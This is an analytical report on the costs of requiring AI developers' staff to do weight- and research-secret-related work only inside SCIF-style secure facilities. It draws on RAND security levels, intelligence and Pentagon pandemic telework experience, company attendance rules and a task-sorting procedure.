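# On-site-only work in secure facilities and what it would cost AI developers

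## What a secure-site rule requires and how its cost is made up

A secure site is a building or room with controlled entry, where staff do sensitive work on systems that nobody can reach from outside. Governments have run such sites for decades, mostly for intelligence and defence work. Since 2024, several groups of security researchers have set out what it would take to run them at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of their designs include a secure-site mandate, a rule that staff may do specified work only inside a secure site, whatever their preference or circumstances. The cost of such a rule depends on what it forbids and how people worked before it.

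### A working day in a SCIF

The most familiar secure site is the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, an accredited room where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's facilities command, defines sensitive compartmented information as Secret or Top Secret material that derives from intelligence sources, methods or analysis. *ICD 705*, the governing directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), allows people to process, store, use or discuss such material only in an accredited SCIF. This rules out discussing it on a phone call from home as well as keeping it on a laptop there.

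Under an older directive from the Director of Central Intelligence, a SCIF can be a single room or a whole installation, and anyone without the right approval needs a continuous escort inside. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, says American private companies have over ten thousand secure areas and describes them as ordinary offices and laboratories with strange locks, heavy doors and no personal electronics.

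Workers leave their phones and laptops outside, in lockers if the site provides them. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a membership body for the field, reports in *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023) that rules on fitness trackers and on registering medical devices vary from building to building. Inside, workers use a network separate from the public internet. Firewalls can block personal email, so they may not see a message from a school or doctor until a break. Research staff constantly need to bring in data from unclassified systems. INSA calls this process inefficient and says the obstacles differ by company and agency. In a 2025 training sheet, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) tells staff to check who is within earshot before they talk about the work, to turn screens away from windows, and to warn the room when an uncleared visitor comes in.

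Staff cannot take work home or log in to the network from outside, so an idea they have at ten at night has to wait until morning. Jim Danoy, in *The US Intelligence Community's Complicated Relationship with Telework*, recalls spending most of his more than 35 years as an intelligence analyst in windowless vaults. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers (people whom a government has vetted and approved for access to classified information), warns newcomers that changing their habits is a bigger adjustment than the paperwork. There are limited exceptions, such as the pilot schemes INSA mentions that let people do classified work from any location, though so far only up to the Secret level.

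### Four rules that people confuse

Telework means working from home or another approved place on some days while still reporting regularly to an employer's site. Remote work means having no regular duty to report to a site. Hybrid work means regularly splitting the week between the office and home, so most hybrid workers are teleworkers.

Employers restrict these arrangements in at least four ways, and arguments about "making people come in" tend to run them together.

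| Rule | Days on site | Sensitive systems reachable from home? | Phone and open internet at the desk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time office attendance | All | Yes, if the employer permits it | Yes |
| Hybrid attendance | Some fixed number or share | Yes, if the employer permits it | Yes |
| Ban on remote access to certain systems | As many as the work on those systems takes | No | Depends on the room |
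| Full-time work inside a secure room | All | No | No |

An attendance rule requires people to work on site but doesn't stop them from also connecting to every system from home. An access ban limits where a system can be reached and lets people do the rest of their job anywhere. A secure-site mandate is an access ban that also requires a guarded room for the protected work, so the time staff must spend on site depends on how much of their job it covers. Someone who needs the protected system one day a week could work from home the other four. INSA recommends roughly this arrangement for intelligence staff under the name "blended work week", with classified tasks done in a SCIF and unclassified ones elsewhere.

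A return-to-office mandate is an employer's order that staff who had worked from home must come in on some or all days. These staff keep their phones and internet access at work and can usually still log in from home in the evening, so a study of such a mandate can measure the effects of losing home days and commuting, but not the effects of working in a secure room.

### What security researchers propose for AI developers

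The proposals are meant to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. RAND, a US research organisation, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that creating weights takes enormous computing power, data and research, while running a stolen copy takes only modest computing power per query and some knowledge of the model's architecture. Working away from the office gives thieves more places to attack. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes breaking into an employee's home, tampering with a laptop in a hotel room, and the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with unpatched media software on an employee's personal computer. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, said in a talk titled *Security* that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to scale that back.

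RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted defences into five security levels, each designed to resist a stronger class of attacker than the last. At level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professionals, employees may still work with the weights from home if they use a hardware security key and a VPN (an encrypted connection into the company's network). Level 3 adds protection against insiders, people with legitimate access who steal, leak or sabotage, by choice or under pressure. It offers a choice of three controlled ways to use the weights, one of which is a computer cut off from every network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave, with access limited to 50 people. Level 4 bans phones and laptops near the machines that hold the weights.

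RAND makes on-site work the general rule only at level 5, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Staff interact with the isolated network "locally and in person", except through connections critical to production. Nobody works with the system alone, and no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave the network in a month. RAND expects model training to happen on that network, along with at least the research that needs direct access to the weights. It asks for protection equivalent to the government's own for sensitive compartmented information, though without government accreditation. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

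RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The number of people covered may affect the cost of a mandate more than any detail of the building's physical security, because a rule would be a staffing problem if it covered thirty people but would change how the company works if it covered a whole research division.

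RAND's successor report makes the larger group look more likely, at least at the top level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers research secrets, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Such a secret can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and it exists in code, documents and people's heads at once. At the report's level 4, staff may reach systems that hold these insights only from a small set of approved, fixed office locations. They may not do so while travelling or from coworking desks, even where a VPN would work, and guards or scanners check people as they leave. The level 5 measures include a ban on remote work on insights, buildings that meet SCIF standards, travel restrictions, and possibly living quarters on or next to the site. Almost every researcher at a frontier developer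 handles some of these insights, while far fewer need access to the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would take but do not recommend one. They note that a developer could reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights, which would leave a good deal of research open to telework. Their experts mostly agreed that the highest levels are expensive but disagreed about whether the added security justifies the expense.

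*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out building requirements for level 5. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers and government specialists. Every machine and every access point for the protected network must be inside "Red Zones", windowless enclosures built to SCIF specifications. Each entrance has a mantrap (a pair of interlocking doors that controls entry), wireless devices are banned, and two fully vetted people must be present at all times. The draft allows several linked sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, which would spare many staff a move. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to this regime within six months of deciding to, so a company could build the rooms years before it imposes the rule.

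It is unclear whether a private company could manage this alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that level 5 needs isolated facilities at secure locations and counterintelligence help that only a government can supply. It adds that companies will underinvest because much of the benefit goes to society. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company's own vetting of staff can ever be good enough.

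### Where the cost comes from

A contractor can quote a price for construction and guards, but the six costs that arise from the rule's effects on staff are less obvious.

People may get more or less done on site than at home, so the change in output could be a cost or a saving. The effect could differ between writing code alone and working out an idea with colleagues. INSA reports that intelligence staff became more productive when the pandemic brought them more flexibility, but it gives no measurements.

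Some people will leave, which raises attrition (the share of staff who leave in a given period, usually a year). The employer loses their work while the post is empty, then pays to recruit and train a successor. It may also have to pay others more to stay. INSA suggests extra compensation, such as a 25% salary bonus for people who spend at least three quarters of the month in a SCIF. This is an industry recommendation, and nobody has shown that it is the market rate.

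The rule also shrinks the pool of possible hires, because some candidates live too far away, will not accept the conditions or cannot pass the vetting. This loss is easy to overlook because they never appear on the payroll. Daily work becomes less convenient too. Staff queue at the door, can spend an hour bringing a file across from another network, and can miss a call from their child's school. Finally, on-site-only work stops if a fire, an epidemic or a long power cut closes the site, whereas an ordinary software company can send everyone home and carry on. When COVID-19 arrived, Danoy writes, intelligence agencies put staff on shifts to reduce the number of people in the offices and gave those at home unclassified training courses to keep them busy.

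These items overlap. A pay rise that persuades people to stay reduces departures, so including both the full cost of the rise and the cost of the departures it prevented counts the same loss twice. Friction overlaps with lost output in a similar way, since an hour spent waiting for a file is also an hour of lost output.

### Counting only what the rule adds

The estimate should include only the marginal cost, which is the cost a mandate adds to what the employer already bears under its present working pattern. For an engineer who already chooses to come to the office five days a week, an order to attend five days would change almost nothing, apart from removing her freedom to stay home when she needs to. If her desk moves into a room where phones are banned, she loses the use of her phone there every day, although her attendance has not changed. A colleague who works at home on Mondays and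 Fridays loses the use of his phone and two home days a week. The estimate should count those two days but not the three he was already commuting.

The same logic applies to security rules already in force. If a developer has blocked remote access to its weights, the people who work on them already have to do that work on site, so a new mandate adds costs only where it covers other work or other people. A cost estimate that assumes everyone currently works from home will be far too high for a company where most people come in.

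### The nearest precedent, and how it differs

Defence and intelligence staff are the obvious group to learn from, partly because the AI proposals are modelled on the rooms they work in. RAND's reports and the task force's draft all refer to the government's SCIF specifications. The pandemic also created something close to a natural experiment, because office workers around these staff were sent home while much of their own work could not be done there.

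Frontier developers pay researchers far more than the government pays analysts, so the same percentage raise costs more per person, and a lost month of work presumably does too. But a developer can improve an offer overnight, which an agency tied to a public pay scale cannot do.

AI researchers and intelligence analysts also have different outside job options. A SCIF manager whom INSA quotes found it very hard to attract people who could work from home, without the restrictions, for a lot more money. An analyst who wants to keep doing classified analysis will mostly have to do it in another SCIF, while an AI researcher may be able to do much the same work at a rival developer that has no mandate. Departure rates from the intelligence world may therefore underestimate departures from a developer that adopts the rule alone, but be more accurate if its competitors adopt it at the same time.

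The last difference is that cleared workers went through government vetting and usually knew about the windowless room before accepting the job, so many people who would have hated it never applied. AI researchers accepted their jobs under different terms, which would now change. It is also unclear what vetting they would face. Thiergart and colleagues propose a company-run scheme that interviews employees and their references, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, at their top level, would limit some insights to people cleared by a single country or vetted in an equivalent way. A strict version of that limit would exclude foreign nationals from the most sensitive research, and the loss from narrower hiring could then exceed any loss from ending work from home.

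## Finding out how AI developers' staff work now

Any cost estimate has to start from how many staff a developer has, how many days a week they now spend in the office, and what work they do elsewhere. A developer can get most of this information from its own badge readers and login records. Outsiders have to rely on job adverts, leaked memos and a few press interviews, which cover the five large American developers unevenly.

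### What the written rules ask for

As of August 2026, OpenAI still tells applicants for research jobs in San Francisco to expect three office days a week. For at least one research team, it also says it is open to "exceptional remote candidates".

Anthropic has a looser rule. In its job adverts, it expects all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time and warns that some roles need more. According to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff live in the Bay Area and come in regularly, while some live further away and come in for one week a month. One week a month is about 25%, so the minimum seems to describe the long-distance staff and is a poor guide to how a typical engineer works.

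Google's rules presumably apply to Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Staff may work from home two days a week and from anywhere for up to four weeks a year, though Fortune (2025) reported that even one day of working from anywhere now counts as a full week. Google has also been reducing its number of fully remote staff. Fortune reported that early in 2025 Google told some of them to come in three days a week or take a buyout.

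Meta has required staff to work in the office three days a week since September 2023, according to the workplace news site Allwork.Space. Its subsidiary Instagram called US staff in for five days a week from 2 February 2026. Fortune (2025) reported exceptions for remote employees and for the New York office until it had enough space. Meta's AI lab may have its own practice, but the company-wide rule is the best available guide to it.

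SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, is the strictest of the five. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advert for engineers in Palo Alto, describes a team that usually works from the office five days a week, with days at home "when required". Its advert for a *Human Resources Coordinator* rules out remote and hybrid work. The requirement varies by role, though. The job board Welcome to the Jungle lists another Palo Alto role at two to five days a week in the office and one in Bastrop, Texas, at five.

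Under a literal reading of these rules, staff can work from home nearly four days a week at Anthropic, two at OpenAI, Google and most of Meta, and usually none at SpaceX's AI division. Staff who aren't remote would lose at most that many home days under a secure-site mandate, and fewer if they already come in more than they have to.

### What people actually do

Many staff probably come in more often than the official rules require. In a February 2025 memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff working on Gemini, its main AI model, to be in the office at least every weekday. He called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot of productivity" and complained that some people worked less than that and a few did the bare minimum. Fortune (2025) reported that the official rule stayed at three days. The memo is evidence of pressure to attend, but it also suggests that some staff weren't coming in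 every weekday, since Brin would have had little reason to ask for this if everyone already did it.

The companies know where their staff work. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's managers track attendance through the ID cards that open the doors, and that staff have to update their location every day. None of the five companies seems to have published such records.

TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (August 2026) summarises BBC interviews in which some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025, and spoke of going in on a Saturday or Sunday to catch up or to check that nothing had broken. People who talk to reporters about overwork are not a random sample, and 90 hours is a peak. Still, someone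 who works 70 hours a week and spends ten hours a day in the building from Monday to Friday has another 20 hours to do, either in the building at the weekend or at home. The cost of a mandate depends a good deal on how those hours are split.

One incident shows that staff can still work from home even where most people come in. In August 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home on a Monday and Tuesday because its security contractor had warned of a guards' strike. The guards' union said it knew nothing about a strike, according to *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026).

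### Headcount, pay and departures

Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the cost per worker at $107,000 a month, which implies about 5,300 workers at Anthropic. That includes sales, legal and administrative staff, so the technical headcount is lower by an unknown amount. The job boards list SpaceX's AI division only as having more than 1,000 employees. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, gave OpenAI's headcount as 770 in 2023, when Anthropic had 300. Anthropic has since grown almost eighteenfold, so the 2023 figures are too old to use for either company.

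Advertised salaries are far below what an employee costs. Anthropic offered $405,000 to $485,000 for a staff software engineer in 2026, and Welcome to the Jungle lists an xAI role at $180,000 to $440,000 plus equity. Kabir's monthly figure for the average employee comes to about $1.28 million a year, and stock presumably explains most of the gap. Pricing a lost month of work at salary alone would therefore underestimate its cost by more than half.

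None of the five seems to publish an annual departure rate. The closest figure is investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reported in November 2026. Growth alone would produce a median that short, even without heavy turnover. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the company's own employment study. If headcount rose by the same number each month, it passed half its present level nine months ago, and the median employee would have nine months' tenure even if nobody had left.

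So the normal departure rate has to be assumed, and a careful estimate would try a range of values. The estimate depends less on this rate than on the extra departures that a mandate causes, and studies of return-to-office mandates at technology firms give more direct evidence about those. Rapid growth also makes staff surveys outdated quickly. If a company triples in a year, a survey from twelve months ago covers at most a third of its current staff.

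### Turning attendance into one number

The later steps of an estimate need the affected share, which is the proportion of covered staff whose working week the mandate would change. Covered staff are those who do some of the work that must stay inside the secure facility. For each of them, let *d* be the number of days a week that the protected work takes, and *a* the number of days the person already spends in the office. The mandate takes away *d* − *a* home days if *d* is larger than *a*, and none otherwise. The affected share is therefore the proportion of covered staff for whom *d* is larger than *a*.

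The table uses a hypothetical developer with 1,000 covered staff in three groups. It compares a mandate for staff whose protected work fills the whole week with one for staff whose protected work takes three days a week.

| Group | Staff | Office days now | Home days lost per week if protected work takes five days | Home days lost per week if it takes three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in five days | 400 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
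| Hybrid | 500 | 3 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fully remote | 100 | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,500 | 300 |

In the five-day case, the mandate changes the working week of 600 people, an affected share of 60%. Together they lose 1,500 home days a week. An estimate that assumed everyone now works from home every day would have counted 5,000. In the three-day case, only the remote staff lose home days, and the affected share falls to 10%. This assumes hybrid staff can fit all their protected work into the days they already come in, which is optimistic in the week before a model release.

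The number depends just as much on how closely practice follows the written rules. Suppose half of the 500 hybrid staff already come in every day, because their manager wrote a memo like Brin's or because they like the free dinner. The five-day case then affects 350 people, or 35%. Public information isn't enough to choose between 35% and 60% for OpenAI or Google. The share is probably well below both for SpaceX's AI division.

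The share also groups together people who face very different changes. A hybrid worker who loses two home days has to commute more each week, while a remote worker has to move house or leave. A separate count of people who live beyond commuting distance would be useful, because average attendance can't be used to identify them. An Anthropic employee who flies in for one week a month has about the same average as one who lives across the bay and comes in on Tuesdays and some Thursdays, but the first should be counted with the remote staff here because only the second can easily come in more.

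### What attendance figures miss

Badge records don't show what work people do after they leave the building. Training a large model takes weeks or months of continuous computing on thousands of chips. If the run fails overnight, an engineer with a laptop may be able to restart it from home. Under an on-site-only mandate that covers the training system, someone has to be in the building already or drive in, or the chips sit idle until morning. The BBC's interviews suggest that this sort of work is common. Meta staff on AI projects described late nights, weekend work and a feeling of being on call, and Amin Shali, a former Google engineer, said that failures in internal systems often kept engineers working through the night. They didn't say how much of this work they did at home.

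AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have probably made access after hours more valuable. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents directed by staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts the ratio at 19 to one in the research organisation and reports that about 80% of the time in these agent sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. A two-minute reply from home in the evening can therefore start hours of work overnight. If staff can work only on site, an employee who spends 50 hours a week there can't send such replies during the other 118 hours.

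It is hard to say how much developers would lose from this. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters much to the business. If agents already wait for most of the day, having them wait overnight too may make little difference, and staff could learn to queue longer tasks before going home. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention limits what agents produce, so a rule that restricts when people can attend to agents probably reduces output somewhat.

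Travel is also easy to miss. A Google employee who comes in three days a week and uses all four weeks of the work-from-anywhere allowance spends twelve fewer days a year in the office than the weekly rule implies. In its advert for a *Lead Grok Engineer* in Palo Alto, xAI says it expects candidates to travel. Staff in other countries can go to the office every day and still be far from the secure site. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so if Google put protected work only in a Californian facility, the mandate would affect a London researcher with full attendance as much as one who works from home. Defining *a* as days at a place that will have a secure site would fix this, though a developer might need to build more than one.

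### Would a mandate be nearly free?

Given the five-day weeks and weekend shifts, a reasonable first guess is that a mandate would barely change commuting at SpaceX's AI division, though this doesn't show that it would cost frontier developers almost nothing overall. People whose commute stays the same have less reason to quit or ask for more money when the rule arrives. The mandate would also bring them fewer benefits. If working side by side makes researchers more productive, these people already have that gain, so it can't be credited to the mandate.

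The argument is weaker for the other four. OpenAI, Google and Meta let most staff work at home two days a week, Anthropic requires even less time in the office, and all four have had some staff living further away. The evidence for an in-person culture also comes largely from executives' memos and recruiters' adverts, which describe the attendance management wants.

Even with full attendance, several drawbacks remain. Staff still can't use their phones or the open internet at their desks, and the developer still has fewer people to hire from. OpenAI, for example, would lose the exceptional remote candidates it now accommodates. xAI's advert allows days at home when required, and a mandate would end these for protected work. The developer would also need enough secure desks for everyone, and Instagram's delay in New York shows that even ordinary desks can run short. Anthropic's response to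 the strike warning wouldn't be possible for staff whose work had to stay inside the facility.

For staff who already come in every day, access after hours may well be the largest of these. A developer could get a first measure of it within a few weeks by checking how often and when people log in from outside the building to the systems it plans to protect.

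## Deciding which work must stay on site

The number of home days a mandate takes away depends partly on *d*, the number of days a week each person spends on protected work. A developer can't get *d* from badge records and has to go through the work to decide which parts need the secure site. The US Department of Defense had to do much the same for a vast workforce in spring 2020, with very little notice.

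### How the Pentagon moved its office work home

*DOD Seeing Enormous Jump in Telework, Remote Collaboration* (Vergun, 2020) reports that about 95,000 defence staff teleworked before the pandemic and more than a million did by mid-June 2020. The existing remote connections couldn't carry them all. On 27 March the Department of Defense launched the Commercial Virtual Remote environment, a temporary, defence-only version of Microsoft Teams with file storage and online Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Staff could use it on their own laptops and phones.

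The Department of Defense had activated over 900,000 accounts by 13 April, 250,000 of them in a single day, according to officials in its *Defense Department CIO and Joint Staff CIO Brief Reporters*. Only 78,000 users were active that morning, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to use, as are the 3.2 million accounts that Vergun reports for the middle of the year. The department's *DOD Looks for More Robust, Enduring Telework Capacity* (2020) reports over a million users in October, which is a better measure.

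For an AI developer, the rules on what could go into CVR matter more than the software. The U.S. Navy's *DOD Commercial Virtual Remote (CVR) Collaboration Environment* (2020) let staff use CVR for much of their "controlled unclassified information", material that isn't secret but still needs protection. The order excluded controlled technical information, naval nuclear propulsion data, law-enforcement data and most personal data. No classified work was allowed. The Naval Postgraduate School's *COVID FAQS Commercial Virtual Remote Environment* told users not to discuss or draw classified information there, and not to download anything from CVR onto their own devices.

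These rules were based on the type of information rather than job title. Someone who designs submarine reactors could in principle hold a budget meeting on CVR from home, then go on site to work on the drawings. The department could write such rules within days because its staff already labelled information by sensitivity. Dana Deasy, its chief information officer, said it had kept its classifications and looked for ways to let people work within them. An AI developer without comparable labels would have to create them first, which could easily take longer than setting up the software.

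The department relaxed its own rules even though it had labels for its information. It rated CVR at "impact level 2", which is meant for public or non-critical information, and its own description puts controlled unclassified information at level 5. It still allowed some of that information on CVR, presumably for the sake of speed.

The department shut CVR down on 15 June 2021 and replaced it with a stricter permanent system, the Department of Defense's *DoD 365*. According to King's *Air Force transitions from CVR Teams to more secure systems*, Air Force staff had to log in with a smart card, whereas CVR had required only a name and password. The U.S. Navy's *End of Life (EOL) of Commercial Virtual Remote (CVR) Teams* reminded sailors that they could no longer keep controlled information on non-government devices. The U.S. Marine Corps (2021) had limited CVR from the start to people with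 unusual needs so that it could focus on the permanent system. Marines had to save their own CVR files because nobody would transfer them centrally. Some work that people had done on their own phones for over a year therefore went back to government machines, though not necessarily to the office.

### What teleworkers couldn't do from home

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Access to Department of Defense Information Technology and Communications* (DODIG-2021-065, 2021) has the best count of what staff could and couldn't do. In August 2020 the inspectors sent a 43-question survey to 269,282 military and civilian staff and got 56,057 replies (20.8%). They also interviewed technology officials from ten parts of the department.

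The sample is lopsided, so the percentages describe the respondents and shouldn't be read as estimates for the whole department. The inspectors left out the intelligence agencies to keep sensitive data out of the results. They sampled the armed services but invited every eligible civilian at the smaller defence agencies, who made up about 3% of the population but a third of the invitations. The replies therefore lean towards office staff such as auditors and contracting officers. The inspectors also suspected that people with computer trouble were more likely to answer.

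Of those respondents, 88.2% teleworked at least some of the time and 55.8% did so full-time. About 14.5% of the teleworkers who answered the question, or 6,694 people, needed classified information for a significant portion or key aspect of their work, and only 848 of them could access it off site. The others had to go in for it, postpone the work or do without the information. Still, all of them did some work at home, so a job that depends on classified material doesn't have to be on site all week.

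About 19% of teleworkers had work they couldn't complete because they were teleworking, and 57% of those who rated that work called it important or very important. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for unfinished work | Responses |
|---|---|
| Documents or resources kept at the workplace | 4,663 |
| Classified information or systems | 3,420 |
| Meeting clients, vendors or others in person | 2,839 |
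| Meeting the team in person | 2,244 |
| Travel restrictions | 2,190 |

Needing ordinary files and equipment was an obstacle for more people than secrecy was. A task can therefore look tied to the site when the only obstacle is that nobody has scanned the documents. A developer that counts such tasks as protected will overestimate *d*.

Among respondents, 47.0% thought their productivity had risen, 41.1% saw no change and 11.9% thought it had fallen. Most of them also wanted to keep teleworking, so their reports of higher productivity are weak evidence about actual output.

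### What intelligence agencies could do outside a SCIF

Intelligence agencies started with almost no telework. Federal News Network reported that in fiscal 2018, one person at ODNI was eligible for remote work, 93 CIA employees teleworked during the year, and 54 FBI employees did so for at least a day.

For the RAND study *Moving to the Unclassified*, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018) examined seven federal agencies that already worked outside government facilities and interviewed staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps. They found that current laws allowed intelligence agencies to do unclassified work outside SCIFs, but that agencies' own policies and technology could hinder it. The functions that could move differed between agencies. They also warned that moving people out might not save money, and advised agencies to decide on operational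 grounds such as continuity in an emergency.

ODNI's pandemic guidance in April 2020 was permissive, so each agency worked out its own arrangements. Chris Bellios, whose company supplied staff to several agencies, told Federal News Network that some issued government laptops and let contractors do the unclassified parts of their work at home. Others ran two shifts in the classified offices, from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. and from 3 to 11 p.m., with an hour between them for cleaning, or brought in different groups in alternate weeks.

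More work turned out to be portable than managers had assumed. INSA quotes Trey Treadwell, whose team looked for unclassified work it could do remotely and found that much of the redesign of business processes didn't need a SCIF. *The Future of the IC Workplace* (Linnebur, Callsen and colleagues, 2020), a paper from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, suggested piloting remote work in human resources, finance and research. It also proposed giving new hires unclassified tasks while they wait for clearance. An AI developer with a slow vetting process could do the same.

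In May 2020, the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, told supervisors to develop unclassified projects for every employee, amounting to 20% of their schedule, or one day a week. This was a target, and nobody seems to have published how useful the projects were. Some may have been busywork, like the training courses Danoy describes. An AI developer sorting its own tasks should count only work it would want done anyway.

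Linnebur and colleagues went further and proposed moving large parts of mapping and open-source intelligence to unclassified networks, while smaller groups of analysts in classified rooms would combine the results with secret data. Their paper argues for the idea but doesn't report a trial of it. Still, it shows that the amount of protected work isn't fixed, since an employer can redesign the work as well as decide which parts must stay on site.

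Some staff did classified work at home. Officials said at the Department of Defense briefing that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, raised its capacity for handling classified information at home from 261 to 404 early in the pandemic and expanded a separate pilot from one to 492. The equipment was less dependable than an ordinary government laptop. In the DoD Inspector General's survey, 9% of the 1,117 people who rated a device for off-site classified access had never got it to work, compared with 0.4% for government laptops.

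The inspectors' questionnaire also mentioned government mobile devices that could reach Secret or Top Secret phone and information services. But according to Federal News Network's *DoD, IC juggling telework, workforce flexibilities to accomplish classified work*, the State Department's intelligence bureau, which already did most of its work on unclassified systems, didn't try to set up remote access for its more highly classified work because it decided that would be too difficult to do in a rush. A developer that wants SCIF-level protection for its weights shouldn't count on finding an approved way for staff to work on them from home.

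### A sorting procedure for an AI developer

Bill Evanina, then head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, asked whether a top-secret clearance really means that everything a person does is classified. One respondent to the inspectors' survey estimated that about 80% of their job could be done remotely, but their job description ruled out telework. Sorting by job title would keep that person on site all week, so the procedure below sorts hours of work instead.

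1. Staff list their tasks for two ordinary weeks and for one week before a release, with the hours each task takes, including evenings and weekends.
2. They mark every task that needs model weights, training code or unreleased results. Conversations count, since research secrets can leak through them. If an AI agent does the task, the mark depends on what the agent can read.
3. For each marked task, they check whether some of it could be done without the protected material, and split it if so.
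4. The developer adds up the marked hours for each person and notes the days on which they fall.
5. Someone outside the team checks a sample of the decisions, looking for needless marks as well as missing ones.

The marked hours give a range for *d*. Let *h* be a person's marked hours a week, *w* the hours in their working day, and *n* the number of days a week on which marked tasks now come up. If the person can group those tasks, *d* is *h* divided by *w*, rounded up. If the tasks have to stay on their current days, *d* is *n*.

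### One week in three jobs

The hours in this example are invented. The researcher and the infrastructure engineer, who keeps the computing systems running, each work five ten-hour days, and the recruiter works five eight-hour days.

| Person | Task | Hours | Protected material needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Experiments on an unreleased model | 20 | Weights, unreleased results |
| | Changes to training code | 8 | Training code |
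| | Discussing results with the team | 7 | Unreleased results |
| | Reading published papers, drafting public documents | 11 | None |
| | Job interviews and administration | 4 | None |
| Infrastructure engineer | Repairing and restarting training runs | 12 | Weights, training code |
| | Maintaining the storage that holds the weights | 8 | Weights |
| | Building tools for the ordinary office network | 20 | None |
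| | Supplier calls and administration | 10 | None |
| Recruiter | Finding and interviewing candidates | 27 | None |
| | Offers and paperwork | 10 | None |
| | Planning hires for an unannounced project | 3 | Unreleased results |

The three people work 140 hours in total, of which 58 (41%) are spent on protected tasks. Each person has at least one protected task, so a rule based on job titles could require all 140 hours to be worked on site.

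Suppose each of them now comes in three days a week. The next table shows how many of their two home days they would lose.

| Person | Protected hours | *d* if grouped | *d* as tasks fall now | Home days lost if grouped | Home days lost as tasks fall now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure engineer | 20 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Recruiter | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
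| Total | 58 | | | 1 | 4 |

Under a rule based on job titles, they would lose six days of working from home. Sorting their work by hours would reduce the loss to four days, and rearranging the week could reduce it to one. The recruiter's week is the easiest to rearrange because she can hold her three one-hour planning meetings on days when she is already on site.

The engineer's case is harder because training runs can fail at any time. His 20 protected hours would fit into two days in theory, but he could keep his home days only if colleagues took turns to be on site, and the nights would still need cover. The procedure should record night hours separately, because *d* counts only days.

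The developer's choice of what to protect matters as much as how it arranges the week. If the mandate covered only weights, the researcher's protected hours would fall from 35 to 20, the recruiter's would fall to zero, and the engineer's wouldn't change. With some grouping of protected hours, none of them would lose a day at home. Weights are also the easiest category to recognise, since they are specific files on specific machines. "Unreleased results" could mean anything from a full set of test scores to what someone might infer from a colleague's good mood after a meeting, so that category needs a written guide with examples. Weinbaum and colleagues recommended clear classification guides to intelligence agencies for much the same reason.

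### Where sorting goes wrong

The most common failure in government seems to be marking too much material as classified. USGIF, an association for people who work on geospatial intelligence, thinks that intelligence agencies tend to overclassify, and Bellios called the federal government "notorious" for it. The incentives favor overmarking, because a person who marks too little may be blamed for a leak, while the burden of marking too much falls on whoever has to drive in. Linnebur and colleagues point out that agencies also mix unclassified material with classified material on classified systems, so people have to enter a SCIF to read things that aren't secret. A developer that moved whole project folders into its secure site would create the same problem. To limit overmarking, it could require a reason for each mark and let the mark expire when the model or result becomes public.

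Information leaks when a developer marks too little work as on-site-only, or when staff chat about correctly marked work outside the secure room. Linnebur and colleagues consider accidental disclosure the main risk of intelligence work outside a SCIF. Suppose a researcher at home messages a colleague who has just left the secure room and asks whether the new method worked. Answering "yes" would disclose an unreleased result. The Navy warned that it might inspect and wipe a personal device that received information barred from CVR, but this helps only after somebody notices the disclosure.

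Better software may not solve this. In the DoD Inspector General's survey, 15% of teleworkers who answered had used tools that their part of the department didn't provide, most often commercial video services such as Zoom. Of those who used outside video services, 65% also said they already had every application they needed. Their main reasons were that official systems were slow or that the outside tools made it easier to work together. A separate audit, DoD Inspector General (2021), also found gaps in the official telework security controls. These findings don't show how often secrets leaked, but a developer that lets staff split their tasks between home and the secure site should expect some of them to use whichever channel is quickest.

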